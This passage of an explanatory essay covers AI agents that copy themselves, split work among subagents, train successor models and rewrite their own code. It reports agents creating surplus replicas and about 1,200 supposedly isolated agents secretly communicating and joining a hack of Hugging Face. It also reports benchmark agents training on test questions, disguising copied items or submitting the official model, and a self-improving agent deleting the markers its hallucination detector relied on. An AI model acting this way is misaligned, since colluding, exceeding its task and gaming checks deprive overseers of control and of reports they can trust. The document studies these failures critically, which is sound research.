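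The main measure was the overuse rate, the share of trials in which an agent created more replicas than the task required. The researchers also counted the total replicas across all ten trials, and combined both measures with the replication success rate in a risk score. Success rates alone would not have shown how much the agents differed in overuse. In the first scenario, Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial, but Qwen created too many replicas every time and Claude never did. In the second scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 created too many in nine of ten trials and Qwen in none.

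Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half the agents showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication" under operational pressure. In their full results, 14 of the 21 agents started more copies than they needed at least once in the first scenario, and 11 did in the second. If a pronounced tendency means doing so in at least half the trials, the counts fall to seven in the first scenario and eight in the second. The results support the finding that many agents sometimes start too many copies, but "pronounced" is too strong a word for over half of them.

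The evidence that agents copied themselves to survive is weaker. In a variation on the first scenario, the researchers told agents not to use any cluster resources, and OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in two trials instead of nine. When they added that failure would lead to a shutdown, the model replicated in three. One more replication in ten trials could easily be chance.

Many of the failures look more like mistakes in keeping track of services and replicas than a drive to spread. One Qwen model picked the first service in an alphabetical list, which wasn't its own, and scaled that service up to ten replicas while the load on its own stayed high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new group of replicas, detected that the old group was still shrinking, and created another. A badly configured conventional program could make similar mistakes.

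None of this amounts to escaping control. The agents had permission to create replicas, and they stayed inside one cluster, where an operator could have capped the number of replicas or deleted them all. They didn't have to break into a machine or pay for one. In the second scenario, the researchers had also defined success as moving to a new group of replicas. Each replica of a closed model contained only the agent software, not the weights, and sent its requests to the developer's servers. An open model needed four GPUs per instance, so its replicas would soon have filled a small cluster.

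Individual developers who give an agent full control of their own cluster face a more practical danger. Zhang and colleagues mention a user whose misconfigured agent added copies indefinitely. An agent like that can crash a service or run up a large bill without leaving its owner's machines.

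## Dividing work among copies: subagents and their limits

Extra copies of an agent are mostly useful when they do different work. A company that runs ten instances on the same question gets similar answers and pays about ten times as much. Developers therefore usually have an orchestrator split the job among subagents.

### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that answers research questions by searching the web. In one test, the task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The system with subagents found the answer, but a single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, did not.

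The orchestrator first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the harness cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then divides the question by company, giving each subagent a few. This is easy here because a subagent can research one company's board without knowing about another's.

The orchestrator gives each subagent an objective, a reply format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. Anthropic began requiring this detail after early versions gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

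Three to five subagents typically run at the same time. Each one searches, judges the results, adjusts its next query, and sends back a summary. The orchestrator merges the summaries and can start more subagents if something is missing. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

Early orchestrators also started too many subagents, sometimes 50 for a simple question. Anthropic fixed this with written rules, such as one agent for simple fact-finding and two to four for a comparison. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead trains the orchestrator in its Kimi agent swarm to delegate. Training changes the orchestrator's weights, so it can improve delegation in ways that instructions alone might not.

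The subagents in Anthropic's system had different instructions, contexts and sometimes tools, but they all ran on the same weights, those of Claude Sonnet 4, and so had the same gaps in knowledge. The orchestrator was Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model. A subagent with a database tool could look things up that the orchestrator couldn't, but the harness could have given the orchestrator the same tool.

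A subagent can focus on its part of the task. If it reads about only three companies, it has room for more pages about them and fewer irrelevant ones to confuse it. The orchestrator gets a short report instead of all those pages, but anything the subagent leaves out of the report is lost to the other agents.

### More agents or more tokens

On Anthropic's own research test, the system with subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Anthropic's single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

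Anthropic acknowledges that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem, so the 90.2% mostly measures the value of using more tokens. Splitting the work still helps, since a single agent's context window fills up long before it can use that many tokens effectively.

A fairer comparison gives the team and the single agent the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In the simplest teams, the agents worked alone and the harness pasted their answers together. Other teams had an orchestrator, debate between agents, or both. The table gives the change in the success rate relative to a single agent.

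| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average over all teams and tasks was −0.3%, so a team was on average no better than a single agent with the same budget.

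Financial analysis divides well among subagents because one can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third can study its operations, all without waiting for each other. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, means looking up the recipe, moving the ingredients into place and then crafting, and each step depends on the one before. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used much of their budget on messages.

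Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. I would treat this as a rough guide at most.

The results fit the rule only loosely. On office tasks, a single agent scored well above 45%, yet a team of debating agents still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored well below 45%, yet a team with an orchestrator did much worse. The statistics are also weaker than the wording suggests. When Kim and colleagues accounted for all 260 results coming from six benchmarks, the link between the single agent's score and performance held up, but its interaction with the number of agents, which the rule depends on, did not. The rule did match 15 of 16 further comparisons on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks. Whether a task splits cleanly seems to matter more, since financial analysis and Minecraft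 had almost the same complexity score but opposite results.

Bigger teams also spend more of their effort talking. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response, grew faster than the number of agents n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent needed about 7 turns, and the formula predicts about 157 for ten agents, although that extrapolates from much smaller teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, when building applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, and the result doesn't show which team size builds the best software.

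### Amdahl's law

Even if the agents never had to talk, the part of a job that can't be divided would limit how much faster a team could finish it. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967. If s is the share of the job that has to happen in sequence, and n copies divide the rest equally:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 20% of a job must be done in sequence, 100 copies need 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the time one copy needs, so they finish 4.8 times as fast.

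| Share done in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

At 20%, going from 10 copies to 100 makes the team only about a third faster.

Anthropic reports that running subagents and searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90%, a tenfold speed-up. If five subagents each ran three searches at once, that speed-up would be possible only if less than 4% of the original time went to work that had to be done sequentially. That is believable when the task is collecting facts about unrelated companies, but few jobs are like that. Anthropic's orchestrator also had to wait for the slowest subagent in each batch, which adds to the sequential part.

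Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup real teams get because it leaves out the time spent on coordination. It can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes a single job of fixed size. A company with 100 unrelated jobs can give each one to a separate copy and have them all done at full speed, if it has the hardware.

### Porting Bun

The rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is an impressive example of dividing work among copies. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. Porting the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are automated loops that hand out tasks to agents, with up to about 64 instances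 running at once. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

The job suited a team of copies unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, so nobody had to design anything, and its code was already split into 1,448 files that different instances could translate. Sumner also settled the shared decisions in advance. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, had agents determine how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and put the results in two documents for every instance to follow. He tried the procedure on three files before running it on all of them.

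Bun also had an excellent verifier. Its test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in a third language, so the same tests could run on the new version. Before the tests could run, Rust's compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, which served as a list of small tasks to hand out. In this phase, the 64 instances worked in groups of four, where one fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes, and one applied the corrections. So only about 16 instances were writing fixes, and half were looking for mistakes.

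The translation itself was fast. Commits on 4 May, the first day in the log, added nearly 800,000 lines, including rewrites, but the translated code didn't work yet. Most of the other ten days went into getting the pieces to compile and pass the tests together, which was harder to divide.

Sumner also spent most of those days reading the output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. When he wanted all the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He added a rule for the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

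All of these figures come from Sumner, whose employer sells the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found some independent evidence that the port is in use. His installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet. This doesn't confirm the cost or the estimate of three engineers for a year. Nobody ran the same port with a single instance to measure what dividing the work added.

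Kim and colleagues found that all their agent teams did worse than a single agent at fixing software bugs. The port doesn't contradict this, because finding a bug is often one chain of reasoning, whereas translating 1,448 files is many separate jobs. Sumner also had no fixed budget.

### Mistakes that copies share

Sumner's reviewers ran on the same model as the instances they reviewed, and still caught serious bugs. This works because some mistakes come from a misleading context or from chance, since a model usually picks its words partly at random. A reviewer with a fresh context, which sees the changed code but none of the author's reasoning, can avoid those mistakes. Other mistakes come from the weights, such as a false belief or a missing skill, and every copy is liable to make them.

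Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, and five copies vote on the answer. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 5.8% of the time. Now suppose half of the errors come from the weights they share, so every copy gets the same 10% of questions wrong. The majority is then wrong about 11% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring that below 10%.

Averaging numerical estimates from several copies follows the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 copies' estimates is only as precise as the average of 4.8 independent ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make AI systems reliable through redundancy and consensus, without improving the individual agents. This should work well against chance errors but hardly at all against errors that every copy makes.

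Bun's 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port but not after) may include some errors of the second kind. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, and each got past the reviewers and the tests. Human reviewers could easily miss these too, so the regressions are only weak evidence of a blind spot in the model.

Early results from mixing different models, an obvious remedy, are disappointing. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web browsing. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in them.

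Checking the answers helps more reliably. Teams that combined their answers without checking them failed at 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent. Kim and colleagues also report that such teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but that number is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers.

Teams can also fail because of how their members work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in records of seven popular multi-agent frameworks. According to the summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from the system's design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from agents misunderstanding each other or not passing on information, and the rest from poor checking or stopping too early. The frameworks often performed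 little better than a single agent. Better prompts weren't enough to fix the failures, although clearer instructions did solve some of Anthropic's problems with duplicated work.

Discussion can make the problem of shared errors worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Many of the failures appeared after the agents first saw each other's answers. Agents agreed too early, or dropped a correct answer because only a minority had given it. Because the study includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how often discussion does more harm than good.

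### Coordination that nobody designed

Agents that share files or machines can interfere with each other's work even when they haven't been given conflicting goals. About two minutes into the full Bun translation, one instance set aside the team's uncommitted changes, another restored them, and then one discarded them. Each command is normal for a programmer working alone. Sumner had to ban these commands and split the instances between four separate working copies of the code.

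In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study of agents obstructing one another, Anthropic expects such encounters to become much more common as agents take on work in shared codebases and markets. It thinks interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those involving people, and points out that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough.

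Agents can also start cooperating when their operator wants to keep them apart. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

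These agents divided up the work without being assigned roles. One agent took over much of the coordination and sent about 10% of all the assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming shared resources and for telling each other to stop, and some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a lot more time.

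The agents duplicated each other's work, and their conventions sometimes broke down into conflict. They also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and shared the goal of fooling the automated scorer. The incident shows that a division of labour can arise without a designer, but not that it would arise among agents with different goals.

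Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the agents' belief that the work would help the group and their general inclination to help their peers. Shared weights may also have contributed, since the agents ran on only a few models and copies of a model are likely to misjudge a situation in the same way. An operator may therefore be unable to rely on one copy in a large group to object or raise the alarm.

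## Producing a specialised successor: new weights and new agent code

If every copy of a model shares a blind spot, removing it requires a successor with new weights or new agent code that catches the mistake. AI systems can now produce both kinds of successor, but in every experiment so far, people chose the base model and decided what counted as an improvement.

### How training specialises a model

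In supervised fine-tuning, a developer who wants a model to write medical summaries trains it on thousands of good ones. At each point in the text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the program rewards the good ones, so the developer needs a way to score answers but doesn't have to supply them. AI companies use both methods in post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant.

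Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, on a teacher model's answers or on the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information: if the teacher gives one word 70% and another 25%, the student learns that both are reasonable, while a single answer would show it only one. Distillation is an obvious way to make a successor for hardware that the parent doesn't fit on, such as the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

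Full fine-tuning produces a second file as big as the original. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. In the standard form, which *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) sets out, the correction to a matrix of weights W is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

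Here r is the rank, which sets how thin A and B are, and α sets the strength of the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning trains all of them. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072 trained numbers, 1/128 as many as full fine-tuning. But the correction can only combine 16 patterns, which limits how much the adapter can change.

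Adapters greatly reduce the amount of data needed to send a specialised copy. At that ratio, an adapter for a 9-billion-parameter model has about 70 million numbers. The home connection that took an hour to upload the model could upload the adapter in about a minute, which is enough if the receiving machine already has the base model. A machine can also keep one set of base weights in memory and switch between many adapters.

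The "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model are blocks of weights inside a single model, not successors to it. A component called a router sends each token to a few experts, so the model uses only part of its weights for each token. Developers train the router and the experts together, and no expert works as a model by itself. The division of work among experts emerges during training and needn't match anything a person would call a speciality.

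### Models that prepare their own updates

A model can write the data for its own fine-tuning. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which the model receives a passage and writes a "self-edit", which contains training data based on the passage and, optionally, settings for the training run. A program fine-tunes the model on that data, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar self-edits.

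After fine-tuning directly on the passages, the model correctly answered 33.5% of questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. Fine-tuning on data that the model had learned to write gave 47.0%, though it still got more than half of the questions wrong about passages covered in its fine-tuning. The model's own data also worked better than data written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, perhaps because nobody had trained GPT-4.1 to write for this particular model.

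SEAL's model only fills in the data and settings for an update procedure that people wrote. People also supplied the passages and the questions. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that improves the harness.

The passages and questions protect SEAL from model collapse, in which models trained on their own output get worse over the generations. Suppose a rare but correct fact appears on average in one of every 1,000 outputs from a model, and its successor trains on 1,000 of them. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it. If every generation trains only on the previous one's output and reproduces the frequencies it finds there, the fact has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Common mistakes are much more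 likely to survive, because they appear in every batch. Filtering the output with a good test removes some mistakes, but restoring a fact that no output contains takes fresh data from somewhere else.

Text-to-LoRA, another method from 2025, creates adapters without a separate training run for each one. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. According to *LatentSkill* (2026), the hypernetwork takes a representation of the task, plus the layer and the part of the layer that need an adapter, and produces the adapter's weights in a single pass. Developers train the hypernetwork beforehand, which is the slow part. They attach its adapters to a base model, measure the errors on example tasks, and use those errors to correct the hypernetwork.

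The user can then store a specialist as a written description and turn it into an adapter when needed. *vSFT* (2026) lists this among the method's main advantages, along with instant adapters for tasks the hypernetwork hasn't seen. *vSFT* itself uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights during a task, based on a supervisor's plain-language feedback. Other 2026 work generates adapters from documents or from written instructions for software engineering.

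A description contains very little information compared with a training set, so most of what the adapter adds must come from the hypernetwork's own training. It should therefore be much easier to generate an adapter for a task that resembles the training tasks than for a skill that neither the hypernetwork nor the base model has any basis for. These systems make specialisation faster, but an instant adapter is weak evidence that a system can acquire an unfamiliar skill.

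### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a tougher test because the agent has to run the whole process. Each agent received a small open-weight base model, a target test on which to improve the model's score, internet access, and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, but no training data or starter code. The benchmark paired four base models, each with up to about 4 billion parameters, with seven target tests, making 28 combinations.

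In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Before training, the model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a training script that used an adapter, and filtered out examples resembling the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7%. A last training run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole process took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for using Claude, not counting the GPU.

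The agents rarely tried anything unusual. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. The agents spent most of their effort improving data and settings.

In the March 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official versions post-trained by the models' developers. The average gives more weight to tests on which official post-training adds fewer points. The untrained models did badly partly because they didn't answer in the required format. When Rank and colleagues showed them a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training them, they scored 18.1%, about five points less than the best agent achieved with ten hours of work.

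Agents have improved a lot since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) includes results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which starts at 4.5%.

| Target test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Writing Python functions | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
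| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the untrained and official models, while the best agent in March closed 36.5%. The comparison is rough because the March figure covers all four base models. The March figure is also above the 30% range that Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers.

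This comparison favours the agents, because they trained a separate specialist for each test, while each official model has to do everything. The agents also had only ten GPU-hours, whereas official post-training takes thousands. Beating the official model at function calling, which means writing a correct request to a software tool, is an achievement under that limit, but it doesn't show that an agent could have built the official model.

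Some agents also cheated. An AI judge checked the agents' code, and any run caught breaking the rules got the untrained model's score. The judge flagged 23 runs for contamination, usually because the agent had trained on the test questions. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from the science test and repeated them ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official model as its own work.

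The evidence is thin for the worrying link that Rank and colleagues see between ability and rule-breaking. The top-scoring Opus 4.6 did have the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had none, while MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 cheated and scored near the bottom. There is stronger evidence of a problem with the headline success. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's official version, but the same agent often trained on that test's questions, which the test's publisher had stored under the label "train". The 89% should come from a clean run, since flagged runs lose their score, but this assumes that an AI judge caught every case.

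Several groups are now trying to make agents better at this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes systems that organise an agent's search for data or split its work into explicit steps. RSI-Dojo generates many post-training tasks so that developers can record agents doing them and train a model on the records. That model would then get better at training models by learning from the work of earlier agents.

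Anthropic tracks a narrower skill, making the code that trains a model run faster. Its models sped up such code by a factor of about 3 in May 2025 and 52 in April 2026. But the size of a speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with, and leading companies have already optimised their own training code. By itself, faster code also produces the same model sooner rather than a better one.

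Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, from August 2026, work on making models behave as their developers intend, which is harder to score than running time. A successor that behaves well on every available test may still behave badly elsewhere, so an agent that optimises the score could make the same kind of mistake as the agents that memorised test questions. On the wider question of automating AI research, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of "No", based on a test called InnovationEval.

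### From proof to testing

Changing agent code is cheaper than changing weights, and an agent that runs on a closed model can do it without access to the model's weights. The idea of a program that improves its own code is much older than language models. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, the average value of its results by a measure fixed in advance.

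Requiring proof prevents the machine from making itself worse, provided its assumptions about the world are correct, but it also makes the machine practically useless for improving an AI agent. Suppose a coding agent considers adding a tool that runs tests. The tool would probably help, but it might confuse the model in some projects. Whether it helps on balance depends on how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool's output, and nobody knows how to prove anything useful about that.

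In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their machine starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, then repeats the following loop.

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's model reads the logs of its own past attempts at coding tasks and proposes one improvement.
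3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. It starts with 10 and gets more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step discards any child that can't edit code and would therefore be sterile in von Neumann's sense. The parent examines its own failures before making changes, so it has some chance of finding a better description deliberately, rather than through random mutation as in von Neumann's account.

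In 2025, after 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from software projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agent learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

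Part of any such score is luck, because the agent that scores best out of many on a small test has usually been lucky as well as good. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the best agent rose from 14% to 38%, a gain of 24 points, but on the full benchmark it gained only 16.5 points. The SWE-bench result comes from 200 tasks, including some that guided the search, so it may also be a little too high.

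Two comparisons help explain the gains. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and improvements tapered off early. This supports the claim that the process was recursive, meaning that better agents were also better at improving agents. In the other, the machine kept only its latest version, and one bad change made every later improvement harder. Keeping an archive of earlier versions avoided this problem, and the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their own parents.

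These scores are now out of date. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% on SWE-bench and considers the benchmark effectively saturated. SWE-bench therefore has too little room left to measure further self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about two weeks for a SWE-bench run, and its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. Better models have since raised coding scores much more than the machine's new code did.

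### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems changed how the search chooses parents and how much of the code an agent can edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the results of each agent and its descendants. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks but whose descendants solve 60% is probably a better parent than one that solves 50% but whose descendants solve 45%. Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and also works outside coding. Live-SWE-Agent, included in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task.

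All of these systems need a way to measure which agents are better. This is difficult for work such as writing papers, which has no answer key, and a fixed test stops being useful once the agents outgrow it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges that score the agents evolve together with them. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

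Scores would be meaningless if the judge changed constantly, so the search runs in epochs. During an epoch, one fixed judge scores every agent while the search develops rival judges. At the end of the epoch, the rivals and the current judge grade a set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. A rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on those examples, and the search then deletes every score that depended on the old judge.

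On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, the Red Queen machine's best agent solved 82.1% of the tasks held out from the search. The best agent from a similar search with fixed judges solved 75.0%. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, where the model scored 68.8% with a standard harness. With that harness at the high setting, it scored 83.0%, so the new code raised the score about as much as the higher reasoning setting did. The advantage over fixed judges is less certain, because the published percentages fit 92 and 84 successes in 112 attempts each, and chance could easily produce that difference in so small a test. On Polyglot, the two methods were even closer, at 71.7% and 69.9%, although the Red Queen search used fewer tokens.

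The approach looks most useful where no test exists. Agents that wrote scientific papers raised their acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the final reviewers were also AI agents, so human scientists might see less of an improvement. Iacob and colleagues found a good way to make judges less likely to accept weak papers. After replacing a judge, they gave later candidate judges credit for rejecting papers that the old one had accepted. Because a judge could earn that credit by rejecting everything, it also had to do well on papers that people had graded.

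Even here, people decided quite a lot.

| System | What it can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Its own weights | Update procedure, passages, questions |
| Text-to-LoRA | Adapters for a base model | Base weights, tasks for training the hypernetwork |
| Agents in PostTrainBench | Another, much smaller model's weights | Base model, target test, ten hours on one GPU |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own agent code | Underlying model, tests, choice of parents, 80 rounds |
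| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agent code and AI judges | Underlying model, examples with known answers, scoring code, search budget |

None of these systems rewrites its own code and also retrains the model that does the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the Darwin Gödel Machine could eventually edit the script that trains its model, but left this out because training takes so much computing power. Until a system retrains its own model, that model's abilities limit how good the new code can be.

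### How successors go wrong

Any search that keeps the highest-scoring agents will also keep agents that cheat, if cheating raises their scores. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long tasks, the model sometimes wrote a tool request and an invented result as plain text, without using the tool. The researchers' harness added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool, so any markers in the model's own text meant that it had invented the tool use.

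One descendant scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting and removing some of the invented results. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers. The detector then had nothing to find, and the model could go on inventing results. The agent did this despite instructions not to change the markers, and even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from it. They noticed by reading the change. A search based on scores alone would have ranked this agent above the one that had partly solved the problem.

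Forgetting is harder to notice because it affects skills that nobody is testing. Fine-tuning for one task changes weights that other tasks depend on. PostTrainBench scores each successor only on its target test, so the Gemma model that learned function calling could have become much worse at conversation without lowering its score. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is less general than the official one. If the fine-tuning used an adapter, removing it restores the original model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive similarly protects agent code by keeping every ancestor available.

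Improvements may also fail to carry over to other work. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. But the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so an agent that evolves on them gets little practice at finding a bug spread across a large project.

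New agent code can also help one model much more than another. Zhang and colleagues put other models into the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested them on SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19.0% with the original code to 59.5% with the evolved code, while OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The two models' original scores were similar, so they would have given a developer little help in predicting this difference.

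## What open-ended innovation means

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its score on a measure that people had chosen, and it could keep improving only until it reached the highest possible score. To continue beyond that point, a system would have to find new problems, new ideas and new ways of judging them. Researchers call this open-ended innovation, but they disagree about what it involves and how close AI systems are to it.

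### Novel, useful and open-ended

Most definitions of creativity require a product to be both novel and useful. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a random string of a thousand letters is almost certainly novel and a photocopied map is useful. Zeng (2026) objects in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* that these criteria apply only to the product. A machine could make a useful proposal without having identified the problem that makes it necessary. Zeng asks whether such a machine deserves to be called creative, but the objection also matters in practice, because a system that can't tell what an idea is good for needs somebody else to notice that the idea is good.

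An open-ended system must also keep producing new things. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness relative to an observer who sees a system's products one by one and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

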